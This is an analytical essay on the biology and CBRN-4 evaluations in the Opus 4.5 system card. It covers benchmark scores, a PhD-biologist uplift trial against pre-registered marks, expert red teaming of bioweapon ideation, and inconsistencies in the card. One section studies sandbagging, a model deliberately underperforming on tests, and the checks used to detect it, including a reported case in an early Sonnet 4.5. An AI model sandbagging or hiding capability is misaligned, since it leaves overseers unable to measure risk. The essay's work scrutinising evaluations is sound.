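| Test | Threshold | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Worrying score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, task 1 | CBRN-3 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.845 | Above 0.80 |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | CBRN-3 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.912 | Above 0.80 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | CBRN-3 | 0.429 | 0.397 | 0.477 | 0.221 |
| LAB-Bench: protocols | CBRN-3 | 0.69 | – | 0.907 | Human level on all four parts |
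| LAB-Bench: DNA sequences | CBRN-3 | 0.71 | – | 0.852 | As above |
| LAB-Bench: cloning | CBRN-3 | 0.56 | – | 0.758 | As above |
| LAB-Bench: figures | CBRN-3 | 0.46 | – | 0.692 | As above |
| Creative biology | CBRN-4 | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.524 | No fixed mark |
| Computational biology: tasks past the lower bound | CBRN-4 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | No fixed number |
| Bioinformatics, questions with a human baseline | CBRN-4 | – | – | 0.732 | 0.623 |

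Opus 4.5 missed only two of the CBRN-3 thresholds, those for DNA screening and LAB-Bench, where it fell short on interpreting figures. Neither failure is much evidence about CBRN-4, since a state programme could make its own DNA and its scientists can read graphs without help.

### Which results could still count against CBRN-4

The strongest remaining evidence came from the six computational biology tasks. Opus 4.5 passed the lower bound on three of them, and Anthropic reported that earlier models had passed the same three bounds. Opus 4.5's failure on the other three was still evidence that it had not reached the CBRN-4 threshold, as Sonnet 4.5's failure had been for that model.

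Anthropic covered these results in one sentence, although it had discussed most of the tasks individually in September. It would have been useful to know how close Opus 4.5 came on the tasks it failed. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that the next model, Opus 4.6, had passed the lower bound on all six tasks. Anthropic concluded that its automated tests for CBRN-4 were largely saturated and no longer helped rule out the threshold.

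The creative biology test gave weaker evidence. The score rose by 0.036, which Anthropic called a slight increase, but this is well within the margins of error for the two earlier models. In September, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* had treated a score similar to those of earlier models as weak evidence against ASL-4, so by that standard this result was also weak evidence against it.

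However, Opus 4.5's score was nearly four times the 14% that biologists with PhDs had achieved. The comparison is rough because the human baseline is preliminary and the two scores cover different sets of questions. Even so, the gap was so large that the test could not support a claim that the model lacked the skill, only that the skill had grown slowly.

The bioinformatics test could not help rule out CBRN-4, because Opus 4.5 beat the human experts on the questions both had answered. It scored about the same on the full test, at 0.737. Thezvi reports that Opus 4.1, the August model, scored 62.1%, so it may already have done about as well as the experts.

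Anthropic confusingly wrote of this result that it could not rule out that Claude performs below human experts. It presumably meant that it could not show that Claude performs below them. Thezvi also found the wording strange, and asked what score would count as a significant acceleration of the work. Anthropic gave no such figure, but argued that the model's lead over the experts was too modest to represent significant acceleration.

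That argument confuses accuracy with speed. The test measures how many questions the model answers correctly. A model that is only as accurate as an expert could still accelerate the work a great deal if it finishes in minutes what takes the expert a day. Anthropic reported no times for either, so we can infer little about acceleration from the size of the lead. The better defence is that these tasks are basic, and that a state programme's main difficulties are probably with other tasks.

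The automated evidence against the model having reached CBRN-4 therefore consisted of three failed tasks and a weak signal from creative biology. Thezvi argued that a company that loses one rule-out test needs another based on more than its own impressions. Anthropic mainly replaced the lost test with evidence from people, which is more than an impression but depends heavily on judgement.

### Why the LAB-Bench scores jumped

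The average score across the four parts of LAB-Bench rose from 0.61 for Opus 4.1 to 0.80 for Opus 4.5, partly because Anthropic changed how it ran the benchmark. This is by far the largest change in the table, apart from the second virology task, for which Anthropic did not test a helpful-only version of Opus 4.1.

For the questions about figures, Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 a tool for cropping images, so that it could look closely at one part of a chart. It also let the model reason at length before answering. Anthropic published results with and without this help for two models:

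| Questions about figures | Without tool or reasoning | With both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3% | 63.7% | 11.4 points |
| Opus 4.5 | 54.9% | 69.2% | 14.3 points |

Under equal conditions, Opus 4.5 was ahead of the earlier model by 2.6 points without the help and 5.5 points with it. The gap between the lowest figure, from the earlier model, and the highest, from Opus 4.5, was 16.9 points, but most of it came from the new setup.

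Anthropic gave no similar breakdown for the other three parts. In November it ran all of them with extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length. In September it had said that it used this mode in most of its evaluations, but not whether LAB-Bench was one of them. If the earlier models answered without extended thinking, that could explain much of the rise in the protocols score from 0.69 to 0.907. If they also used it, Opus 4.5 was much better than its predecessors at understanding laboratory protocols.

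The higher scores are the better guide to risk, because an attacker could also let the model crop images and think for longer. The earlier models' scores on figures, such as 0.46 for Opus 4.1 and 0.49 for Haiku 4.5, therefore probably understated what they could do. The extra help would not have taken them past the LAB-Bench mark, since even Opus 4.5 stayed below human level with it. Anthropic also found that stronger models gained more from the tool and the reasoning. If this pattern continues, tests without them will underestimate each new model by more than the last.

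### Where the card contradicts itself

Several of Anthropic's statements about the biology tests do not match the results it published:

| Statement in the Opus 4.5 card | Published results |
|---|---|
| The score of 0.845 on virology task 1 exceeded Sonnet 4.5's 0.89 | 0.845 is lower, and no better than Opus 4.1's 0.85 |
| Opus 4.5 did better on virology and parts of DNA screening, and comparably on all other tests | It also scored clearly higher on LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test |
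| The model remained below the rule-out threshold for the computational biology tasks | It passed the lower bound on three of the six |
| Current models are "significantly far away" from CBRN-4 | Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic called the rule-out less clear than it would like |
| The CBRN-3 tests include questions about biological weapons | The card gives no result for them |

Anthropic seems to have reused old text. Its summary of the September results had an almost identical sentence about Sonnet 4.5, which did better than earlier models on both virology tasks and parts of DNA screening and about the same elsewhere. The sentence was broadly accurate for Sonnet 4.5, but with the names changed, it was wrong about Opus 4.5 on one virology task and on LAB-Bench. The phrase "significantly far away" also dated from May. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with the plainer claim that current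 models were "short of" the threshold.

The entry for the weapons questions also matches the May card word for word, and the September card left it out, so Anthropic may never have asked Opus 4.5 these questions. The same list omits the DNA screening test, even though Anthropic published results for it.

Anthropic corrected the card several times after publication. On 5 December it fixed a figure number in the section on the virology tasks but did not change the claim about 0.845 and 0.89. It repeated both scores in February, so neither appears to be a misprint.

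None of these mistakes affected the safety level. A score of 0.845 is still above the rule-in mark, and the decision-makers had a separate internal report. But apart from the virology claim, the summary statements made the model look weaker, or further from CBRN-4, than the detailed results did. Anyone who read only the summary would have missed that half of the computational tasks no longer counted as evidence against CBRN-4.

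### Whether the model was holding back

The three failed computational tasks would be weak evidence of the model's limits if it had refused parts of them or done badly on purpose (sandbagging). Anthropic had good reason to look for sandbagging, since Apollo Research had found an early version of Sonnet 4.5 doing it, and Opus 4.5 was about as likely as Sonnet 4.5 to mention that it might be in a test.

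Anthropic made three checks.

Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, covering several versions of Opus 4.5. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded each one for refusals, deliberate errors, unhelpful answers and any sign that the model had considered these. The only real problem was that the two latest helpful-only versions often refused on the DNA screening test. A researcher reviewed the other suspicious cases by hand and attributed them all to grader mistakes.

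Anthropic looked for tests on which a later snapshot of the model scored substantially lower than an earlier one, meaning that the earlier snapshot's 30th-percentile score was above the later one's 70th. Refusals explained all but two of the drops, and Anthropic had also run those tests on helpful-only versions. The other two drops were on AI research tasks that encouraged models to exploit loopholes.

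Anthropic identified patterns of activity inside the model linked to being tested and to refusing requests, then suppressed them while the model answered LAB-Bench questions on protocols and cloning. The model's scores might have risen if it had been hiding its knowledge, but they did not change significantly.

The refusals on DNA screening are awkward because Anthropic creates helpful-only versions to avoid refusals. Earlier helpful-only versions refused less than 10% of the time on every task in this test and did about as well as later ones on other biology tests, so Anthropic did not consider the refusals a major problem. It published the best score from any snapshot, so the refusals probably had little effect on the result. They could have hidden an improvement late in training, but this would not have affected the ASL-4 decision, because the test is for CBRN-3.

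The other two checks could miss hidden ability. A model that underperformed consistently throughout training would show no drop between snapshots. The snapshot comparison also covered only versions of Opus 4.5, so it would not have detected the fall on virology task 1 from Sonnet 4.5's 0.89, though that fall is small enough to be chance. LAB-Bench was a poor test for hidden ability because Opus 4.5 already beat humans on both of the parts that Anthropic used. Suppressing the same patterns during the computational biology tasks would have been more informative, because a low score on those tasks was treated as a sign of lower risk.

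Anthropic acknowledged that its assessment would probably miss subtle sandbagging that the model never mentioned in its reasoning. It thought current models were unlikely to hide sandbagging this way consistently without sometimes revealing their intentions. Thezvi accepted this for now but warned that "that logic won't work forever". He suggested also checking whether a model's abilities are consistent, because a model that feigns weakness on one test must also do so on related ones.

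Opus 4.5 mostly passes that check. It scored higher than any earlier Claude model on the second virology task, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, and it beat human experts at bioinformatics. A model trying to look harmless in biology would be unlikely to do so well. Anthropic's checks are good evidence against widespread refusals and crude sandbagging. They give less assurance about three particular tasks, especially because the 1,000 transcripts were spread over many tests and several versions, so only a limited number can have come from each.

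### One expert, two days

The red teaming was about inventing and designing biological weapons. Anthropic set no pass mark and asked the expert for a detailed report on whether releasing the model would meaningfully help other experts develop new biological threats.

The expert found that Opus 4.5, unlike earlier models, produced some creative ideas for enhanced threats that seemed credible. It also made fewer critical errors when an expert questioned it. In May, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4 was unlikely to substantially help experts develop novel threats. Anthropic called the new findings "a preliminary early warning sign" and planned further tests.

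Anthropic asked the expert whether release would meaningfully help other experts, but it did not publish the answer. Anthropic wrote in its summary that red teaming by "various third parties" had shown some increase in risk, but not enough to require further protections. It is unclear whether the judgment about protections was the testers' or Anthropic's own.

One person's impressions over two days are limited evidence. Another specialist might have found the ideas less credible, and turning a credible idea into a working weapon would take much more work. But this exercise resembled the CBRN-4 scenario more closely than the automated tests did, because a state programme would also have experts who could pick out the model's good ideas. Its result was also different in kind from those of earlier models, whereas most of the automated CBRN-4 results had barely changed.

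Anthropic published follow-up work in February 2026, when it released Opus 4.6. In one trial, 20 people with PhDs in molecular biology had up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on novel biological workflows. According to Anthropic, those with a model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet, and scores did not differ significantly between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The graders did not generally consider any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed.

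Anthropic also had more than a dozen experts red-team Opus 4.6. They found that it was useful for summarising literature and producing many ideas quickly, but that it could not consistently go beyond what scientists had already published. It invented citations and presented plausible and implausible ideas with similar confidence.

These results make the November warning somewhat less alarming. They suggest that Opus 4.5 could speed up a search for ideas without reliably finding new ones, which fits the expert's report of *some* credible ideas. But the trial could have been too small to detect a moderate difference between the two models. Doubling scores is also a substantial effect, and Anthropic had no such result when it released Opus 4.5.

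### What CAISI tested

CAISI's red teaming took at least two to three days of the one-week window. The agency assessed whether Opus 4.5 could suggest accurate protocols and propose novel, creative ideas for biological threats. Anthropic's own expert had considered similar questions, so CAISI's findings could have confirmed or contradicted the early warning.

Anthropic published none of them. The closest it came was the remark about "various third parties", which presumably include CAISI. If so, the agency also saw some increase in risk. Anthropic listed the UK AI Security Institute as another outside tester and wrote that the two bodies' work covered CBRN weapons, among other risks. It published the UK institute's findings on misalignment but nothing from either body on biology.

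Thezvi compared the missing results to how Google mentions safety tests without saying how they turned out. Some secrecy is reasonable, because details of what a model got right could help an attacker. But a brief verdict would have been safe to publish, as Anthropic showed when it summarised its own expert's findings in two sentences. CAISI, rather than Anthropic, may have wanted the results kept private.

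Both government bodies were due to receive a minimally redacted copy of Anthropic's capability report, which would let them check the company's reasoning in more detail than the public could. In February, Anthropic again described CAISI's red teaming, this time of Opus 4.6, without giving any findings.

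## The trial of Opus 4.5 with PhD-level biologists: 1.97 times against a mark of 2

In a controlled trial of Opus 4.5, experts wrote plans for reconstructing a virus. Those who had the model scored 1.97 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio above 2 would be an important signal. None of the other evidence it gathered from people about Opus 4.5 had pass marks.

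### What the experts did

Anthropic asked experts with PhDs to write a step-by-step laboratory protocol for reconstructing a hard-to-make virus. The participants did no laboratory work. One group used a helpful-only version of Opus 4.5, and a control group had only the internet. Deloitte Consulting designed the trial and the marking rubric. Anthropic considered the task representative of the highly specialised knowledge needed to work with catastrophic biological agents.

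The Opus 4.5 card does not say how many people took part. Anthropic gave the numbers in April 2026, in its card for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it did not make generally available. Ten people used Opus 4.5 and eleven were in the control group. Each had 16 hours for the task, spread over four days. Anthropic also described the participants more fully, as biologists with no background in biological weapons or defence, so they weren't necessarily virologists. Neither card's text gives margins of error for the results.

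These participants fit Anthropic's working definition of CBRN-4 fairly well, since it concerns teams of entry-level PhD biologists. The setting fits less well, because each plan took 16 hours, whereas a state programme would have a team of specialists, laboratories and probably years.

### The two marks

Anthropic pre-registered two marks, meaning that it fixed them before it saw the results. Passing either would have been an "important signal of increasing model capabilities":

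- **The uplift mark:** the group with the model scores more than 2 times as high as the control group, on average.
- **The failure mark:** plans written with the model contain fewer than 4.5 critical failures on average, out of 18 possible. That is 25%.

Both were rule-out marks, so passing one would only have cost Anthropic a piece of its evidence that the model was below CBRN-4.

The card does not explain how Anthropic chose either number. The uplift mark was lower than the limit of 2.8 times in May's trial of weapons plans, but that trial's participants were novices and its limit concerned CBRN-3. Experts start with more knowledge, so doubling their score is harder, and it isn't obvious which limit is more cautious.

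### The results

Anthropic published results for three models. The control scores and gains in this table follow from its figures for scores and uplift.

| | Sonnet 3.7 | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score with the model | 0.403 | 0.498 | 0.668 | – |
| Uplift | 1.32 | 1.82 | 1.97 | Above 2 |
| Implied control score | 0.305 | 0.274 | 0.339 | – |
| Gain over control | 0.098 | 0.224 | 0.329 | – |
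| Average critical failures, of 18 | 9.57 (53%) | 8.36 (46%) | 5.8 (32%) | Below 4.5 (25%) |

Opus 4.5 missed both marks, but it missed the failure mark by much more. To pass that mark, the ten plans would have needed at least 14 fewer critical failures in total, 44 instead of 58. That gap is sizeable, but the average number of critical failures per plan had already fallen by 2.56 between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, and another fall about half as large would have closed it.

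The earlier groups were probably small too. If every plan had a whole number of critical failures, the averages for Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7 would fit groups of 11 and 7 people (92 ÷ 11 and 67 ÷ 7), though larger groups are also possible.

### A gap of about one point in 96

The distance from the uplift mark is easy to work out:

- **Control score:** 0.668 ÷ 1.97 ≈ 0.339
- **Score needed with the model:** 2 × 0.339 ≈ 0.678
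- **Gap:** 0.678 − 0.668 = 0.010

Anthropic described a rubric worth 96 points in the Mythos Preview card. If graders used the same rubric for Opus 4.5, the model fell short of the mark by about one point per plan, or ten points across the whole group. It would have reached the mark if one participant in that group had scored ten points higher, or if one member of the control group had scored five or six points lower.

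Groups of ten and eleven people are too small to distinguish an uplift of 1.97 from one of 2. For the May trial with novices, which had similarly small groups, Anthropic gave margins of 11 to 13 points. If individual scores in the expert trial had a standard deviation of 0.13, a 95% interval for the uplift would run from roughly 1.5 to 2.5. The true standard deviation is unknown, but it would have to be tiny for the interval to exclude 2.

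The same uncertainty applies in the other direction, since a result of 2.03 would have shown hardly any more danger than 1.97 did. A mark like this works well when the result is far from it, and here the result was nearly on it. But Anthropic was using the trial to help rule out CBRN-4, and it had the burden of proof. From the uplift figures alone, Anthropic could show that the model had not clearly passed the mark, but not that it was below it.

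### Why two days became four

Participants in the Opus 4 trial had two days, and those in the Opus 4.5 trial had four. Anthropic gave the extra time to both the control group and the group with the model, and calculated each uplift against that trial's own control group. This was the right choice, because dividing Opus 4.5's score of 0.668 by the control score from the Opus 4 trial would give an uplift of 2.44, some of which would be due to the longer deadline.

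The correction has a side effect, because a ratio shrinks when the control group improves. A model that adds 0.30 to anyone's score would have an uplift of 2.11 if the control group scored 0.27, which is above the mark of 2, but only 1.88 if the control group scored 0.34. Once the control group scores 0.50 or more, no model can exceed the mark, because even a perfect score would be at most double the control group's.

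The ratio therefore makes the progress between the two Opus models look small. Uplift rose by 8%, from 1.82 to 1.97, while the gain over the control group rose by almost half, from 0.224 to 0.329. Neither measure is the correct one, but Anthropic called Opus 4.5 "meaningfully more helpful" to participants than earlier models.

It's natural to ask what Opus 4.5 would have scored under the old two-day deadline. That depends on how much the extra time helped the people who had the model:

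| Assumed benefit of the longer deadline to the group with the model | Two-day score | Two-day uplift |
|---|---|---|
| The same number of points as the control group gained (0.065) | 0.60 | 2.20 |
| The same percentage as the control group gained (24%) | 0.54 | 1.97 |
| A larger gain (0.15) | 0.52 | 1.89 |

All three assumptions are plausible. People with only the internet may need the time more, since they have to find and read the literature themselves. In that case, the four-day deadline helped the control group more and made the model's effect look smaller. But people with a model may also use the extra time to question its answers and correct its mistakes. The longer deadline would then have inflated the uplift. Anthropic would have needed to compare groups with the same model and different deadlines to find out which assumption was right.

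Anthropic attributed the difference between the control groups to the extra time, but a difference of 0.065 between two groups this small could be chance, or one group could have had stronger biologists. Anthropic later stated that the Opus 4.5 participants had 16 hours, which is also the length of two ordinary working days. If the limit for Opus 4 was also 16 hours, the later participants had the same amount of working time, with more days to think.

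The failure mark does not depend on a control group, so extra time could only have made it easier to reach. Opus 4.5 missed it even with four days, which is a point in Anthropic's favour. But some of the fall from 8.36 failures to 5.8 may be due to the longer deadline rather than the model.

### Whether the marks were too strict

Anthropic called its marks "highly conservative" for two reasons. A single critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable, so a plan with four failures is about as useless as one with eight. A written protocol may also be a poor guide to what happens when someone tries to carry it out. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues supports the second reason, since novices with AI were no more likely to finish the core tasks than novices without it.

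The point about critical failures is valid but limited. The plans averaged 5.8 fatal errors, so the typical plan was far from working. A biologist who followed such a plan alone from start to finish, without noticing the errors, would clearly fail.

CBRN-4 is about state programmes, which can have several specialists check a draft plan, try each step in a laboratory and fix what fails. An error that ends a lone attacker's attempt might delay a programme by a few weeks. A draft with six serious errors instead of eight or nine could therefore save a programme considerable time, even though neither draft works as written.

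The average also doesn't show how good the best plans were. A programme with ten draft protocols would start from the most promising one, so a plan with only one or two failures would matter more than the group's average. Anthropic did not report how many failures the best Opus 4.5 plan contained.

Like the bioinformatics test, the trial was not designed to measure speed. Everyone had the same amount of time, and the markers judged quality. We can't tell from the uplift of 1.97 whether the control group could have matched the 0.668 with another month of work, in which case the model would have saved them a month.

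Anthropic also chose the marks itself, and it called them highly conservative in the same passage where it reported narrowly missing one. It may well have thought so from the start, but readers have no way to know. The argument would have carried more weight if Anthropic had published it with the marks before the trial.

### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought the evidence in the Opus 4.5 card supported Anthropic's conclusions rather weakly. On biology, he objected that Anthropic seemed to rule out CBRN-4 mostly based on one text-based trial whose result was extremely close to the mark, and that it was unclear how much confidence the trial deserved.

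This is a fair description of the published case. The expert red teaming had produced an early warning, and the government testers' findings were not public. That left the trial as the main evidence from human participants that the model had not reached CBRN-4, alongside the three computational tasks it had failed. "Extremely close" is accurate for the uplift mark but too strong for the failure mark, which Greenblatt did not discuss separately.

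Greenblatt nevertheless agreed with the verdict and thought Opus 4.5 was very likely below CBRN-4, largely for reasons from outside the card. Greenblatt assumed that the model was a fairly continuous step from earlier ones, without a big increase in scale, and drew on other evidence of its general abilities, such as the evaluator METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete. Based on the card alone, Greenblatt would have been much less sure.

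This agreement is uncomfortable for Anthropic, which had to make the case itself, because a sympathetic and well-informed reader accepted the conclusion mainly for other reasons. The assumption of continuity would also fail if a model improved suddenly, which is when a capability test is most needed.

Greenblatt recommended that outsiders review Anthropic's biology tests and reach their own judgement, because the published accounts are so hard to interpret. Anthropic had taken a small step in this direction by asking more virology experts for feedback on the trial. Greenblatt also thought that Anthropic probably still evaluated its models better than other companies did. He thought it would be reasonable for a company to admit that good evaluation is too hard at present and that it is making its best guess, but he objected to presenting such a guess as assurance.

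The next release drew a similar response. In February 2026, thezvi wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was right to release that model under ASL-3, but that its process was "breaking down" and not on track to reach the right answer reliably for Opus 5.

### How later models did

Anthropic repeated the trial for Opus 4.6 and for Mythos Preview. The task was similar, but the deadlines differed, and for Mythos Preview Anthropic also had the model write protocols by itself.

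| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants or runs | 10 | 10 | 12 | 5 |
| Days allowed | 4 | 3 | 3 | – |
| Average critical failures, of 18 | 5.8, later given as 5.6 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Below the original mark of 4.5? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Below the new mark of 1.8? | No | No | No | No |

Anthropic's February card gives Opus 4.5 an average score of 0.61 and 5.6 critical failures, where the earlier card gave 0.668 and 5.8. The figures for Opus 4 stayed the same apart from rounding. Anthropic did not explain the change, and its list of corrections to the February card, which runs to 6 March, does not mention it. If 0.61 is the better figure and the control score is still 0.339, the uplift was 1.80, further from the mark of 2. But the control score may have changed for the same reason. The revision of 0.058 is nearly six times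 the 0.010 by which Opus 4.5 originally fell short of the mark.

People using Opus 4.6 did worse than those using Opus 4.5, averaging 0.52 with 6.6 critical failures. Opus 4.6 was the stronger model on most of Anthropic's other CBRN-4 tests, so it probably wasn't less useful for writing protocols. The shorter deadline may explain some of the drop, and chance could explain the rest. Differences of about one critical failure between groups evidently arise for reasons other than the model's ability. Opus 4.5 had missed the failure mark by 1.3, so its result was less secure than it looked in November.

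Anthropic also changed the failure mark in February, from 4.5 to 1.8 critical failures. After further analysis and expert advice, it said it considered the new figure more representative of the obstacles people face when turning a complex protocol into physical work. It did not mention the uplift mark. The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, which missed both the old and new failure marks.

The new mark did make a difference to the next model, Mythos Preview. Its 4.3 critical failures would have met the mark that Anthropic had registered for Opus 4.5, which made them an "important signal" by the November definition, but the result was unremarkable by the February one. The new mark is easier to defend, given that a single failure is supposed to be fatal, and Anthropic had warned in November that it might revise the number. Still, the company relaxed its standard after Opus 4.5 had come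 near it and before Mythos Preview would have met it.

**Mythos Preview improved the typical plan more than the best one.** Anthropic reported that its users did significantly better than a new control group of six people, but nobody produced a complete protocol. Their best plan had two critical failures, the same as the best plan from the Opus 4.6 group, and all but two participants had at least four.

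Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview five times as an agent with extra tools and no human partner. Each protocol had between three and five critical failures, and the scores fell between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of those achieved by people using the model. PhD biologists working with Mythos Preview therefore generally did no better than the model did alone. Five runs are only suggestive, but a trial of assisted experts may understate what a model can contribute if the experts don't use it as well as they could.

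An outside summary of the Mythos Preview card, *Section 2*, gives average scores of 0.27 for the control group and 0.68 for the solo runs. The solo average would be about 2.5 times the control average, well above the uplift mark of 2 that Anthropic had used in November. People with Opus 4.6 would score about 1.9 times the same control average. These comparisons are rough because the control group was so small and the solo runs involved no people.

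In the same card, Anthropic listed this trial as evidence about *known* biological weapons, since the virus and the method for making it are already in the scientific literature. In November, Anthropic had used it as a test for CBRN-4. For weapons nobody has made before, Anthropic used trials with a different design, in which ten biologists with PhDs had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Outside experts graded the results. They found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed, and they judged the results consistent with those of earlier models.

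Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, no longer listed the protocol trial among its tests. One of the new exercises came closer to measuring speed. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with a specialist in using language models and had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant-disease specialist beat all the pairs with one on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

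That figure is an estimate, and the exercise had no control group working without the model. The exercise also used a much later model and a beneficial task. But a time saving of that size is the kind of acceleration that CBRN-4 was meant to capture, and the trial of Opus 4.5 could not have detected it because it held time fixed and compared scores.

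## The argument that Opus 4.5 could not substantially help a state weapons programme

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 without ASL-4 protections because it judged that the model could not substantially help a state weapons programme. Most of the evidence came from the trial with PhD biologists and the red teaming, but to draw that conclusion from the results, Anthropic also needed to know what such a programme lacks and how much of it a model could provide. It published little about either and admitted that its understanding was limited.

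### The argument in steps

Anthropic did not set out its reasoning as a formal argument. Pieced together from the Opus 4.5 card and the policy, it runs roughly like this:

1. A moderately resourced state programme already has experts, laboratories and money.
2. A model can therefore help it substantially only by designing new weapons, greatly speeding up the work or dramatically lowering technical barriers.
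3. Opus 4.5 did none of these. Experts who used it still wrote plans with errors that would have spoiled them, and it was only modestly ahead of experts at basic bioinformatics.
4. Opus 4.5 therefore falls short of CBRN-4.

The conclusion is probably true, but the premises are less secure than they look, and the resources described in the first premise weaken the evidence in the third.

### What past programmes lacked

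Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies the spread of weapons, compared past state and terrorist programmes in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people over several decades, while Iraq employed far fewer. In her account, both achieved less than their money and equipment would suggest, largely because of how they organised their work. Much of the necessary expertise was tacit, learned by working alongside someone who already had it, and it tended to stay with the group that had developed it. Secrecy and rigid hierarchies kept groups from learning from each other. Transferring work between Soviet sites could take years, even with help from experienced staff.

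This history mostly supports Anthropic's argument. A government that has bought equipment and hired graduates may still be a long way from a weapon. If its main problems are bad management, rivalry between departments, staff turnover and a lack of practical skill, even good written advice from a language model will not solve them.

But the history also suggests that the first premise overstates how much expertise a state programme has. A programme can employ many biologists and still have very few people with the right experience. Secrecy stops it from consulting outsiders and sometimes stops its own teams from consulting each other. A model with broad specialist knowledge could fill some of these gaps, since any team could use it without talking to another department. Officials would probably hesitate to type state secrets into an American company's product, but they would not need to if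 they had stolen a copy of the model.

Scholars also disagree about how long tacit knowledge will remain a barrier. *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime* (2014), by James Revill and Catherine Jefferson, argued long before models like Claude existed that information technology had already eroded parts of it, but warned that ignoring tacit knowledge distorts the picture of the threat. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, "may reduce certain tacit-knowledge barriers" and help speed up biological research. These are weaker forms of two of the three kinds of help listed in Anthropic's definition of CBRN-4.

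The historical record is therefore good evidence that money and graduates are not enough, but weaker evidence about what difference a model would make, because no past programme had one.

### Other ways a model might help

The second premise treats new designs, greater speed and lower barriers as the only important ways to help. However, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) introduces them with "such as", so they are only examples. A model might also help a programme avoid dead ends, or let it manage with fewer people, which would make the programme easier to hide. It might do the work of a specialist the programme could not recruit. That last kind of help arguably counts as lowering a technical barrier, and in 2026 Anthropic made it the centre of a new threshold. None of the tests of Opus 4.5 measured how many specialists the model could replace.

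The argument also covers only biology. The gap is most noticeable for nuclear weapons, because only states have built them and Anthropic publishes no test results on them.

### Errors that a programme could fix

The evidence for the third premise is uneven across the three kinds of help:

- **New designs.** The expert red teamer found some of the model's ideas for enhanced threats credible, unlike those of earlier models. This counts against the premise.
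- **Speed.** Anthropic did not measure it.
- **Technical barriers.** The plans that biologists wrote with the model still contained several critical failures on average. The model also failed three of the six computational biology tasks.

The case therefore depends heavily on the model's errors, which is a problem because a programme with experts and laboratories might correct many of them. Anthropic has to consider that these resources make a state programme harder to help but also better at using imperfect help.

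Anthropic could reply that correcting a plan may take nearly as much expertise as writing it. If only a world-class specialist would notice an error, a weaker programme would miss it. The strength of this reply depends on what kinds of errors the plans contained, and Anthropic had good reason not to publish those details. The red teaming provides slight evidence against the reply, since Opus 4.5 made fewer critical errors than earlier models when an expert questioned it.

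### Three definitions of the same threshold

How much the errors matter also depends on what CBRN-4 means, and Anthropic defined it in three ways. The main text of the policy refers to substantial uplift for moderately resourced state programmes. The appendix describes a team of entry-level PhD biologists approaching the level of a world-class, state-backed team. In its conclusions about Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote that CBRN-4 requires raising a "second-tier" state bioweapons programme to the "sophistication and success" of a "first-tier" one.

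The three definitions give different answers in some imaginary cases:

| What the model does | Main text of the policy | Appendix | Conclusions in the Opus 4.5 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the time an established programme needs to make a weapon it could already make | Crosses | Does not cross | Probably does not cross |
| Gives a programme a new design that it cannot yet produce | Arguably crosses | Does not cross | Does not cross |
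| Brings new PhD biologists close to world-class level | Crosses | Crosses | Probably crosses |
| Raises an experienced second-tier programme to first-tier results | Crosses | Unclear, since the team starts with more experience | Crosses |

The card's wording sets a higher bar than the main text, which depends only on how much a programme improves. The card's wording also requires the programme to catch up with the best programmes. A model that took a programme halfway to that level would surely provide substantial uplift, but it would not meet the card's definition. The word "success" makes the definition even harder to meet, because a programme's success also depends on management, production and luck.

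The comparison with the appendix is less clear. A second-tier programme has presumably achieved more than a group of recent graduates, so it may need less improvement. But under the appendix, the graduates need only "approximate" a world-class team, which is easier than matching its success. Anthropic did not say which countries or abilities belong in either tier, so outsiders can't measure how much improvement is needed in either case.

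The appendix had set a destination since March 2025, and Anthropic called the appendix's version the current definition, so the wording about tiers looks more like a loose paraphrase of the appendix than an attempt to make the threshold harder to reach. But Anthropic also used the main text's broader version elsewhere in the same card, which gave readers two different standards.

The choice matters because Anthropic stressed in its conclusions that protocols written with Opus 4.5 were still not viable. That is good evidence that the model could not take a team all the way to world-class results, but much weaker evidence that it gave no substantial uplift, since a team can make a lot of progress without producing a finished plan. In a similar objection about Opus 4.6, thezvi wrote that some people would call the doubled scores in its trial on novel biology "substantial uplift", and that it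 was not very comforting that none of the plans would have worked from start to finish.

### "Significantly far away" but hard to rule out

Anthropic gave very different impressions of how close Opus 4.5 was to the CBRN-4 threshold. When describing the tests, it judged current models to be "significantly far away" from the threshold, but in its conclusions about the release, it wrote that ruling out CBRN-4 was "less clear" than it would like and that doing so clearly might soon be difficult or impossible.

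These statements could both be true, because a company might think a model is probably far from a threshold while being unsure where the threshold lies. But Anthropic expected that it could not clearly rule out the next model or two reaching the threshold, which should still have been possible if the distance were really large.

The more cautious statement is more credible because Anthropic wrote it about Opus 4.5 and gave reasons for it. Anthropic had used the phrase "significantly far away" since May, before it tested this model. The sentence just before that phrase also described the work on ASL-4 threat models as "still preliminary", so Anthropic could hardly be sure that its models were far from something it had not finished defining.

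Anthropic attributed much of its uncertainty to gaps in its understanding of the threat, partly because it had limited access to information. It named three things it did not understand well:

- **The actors:** which programmes might use a model, and what they can already do.
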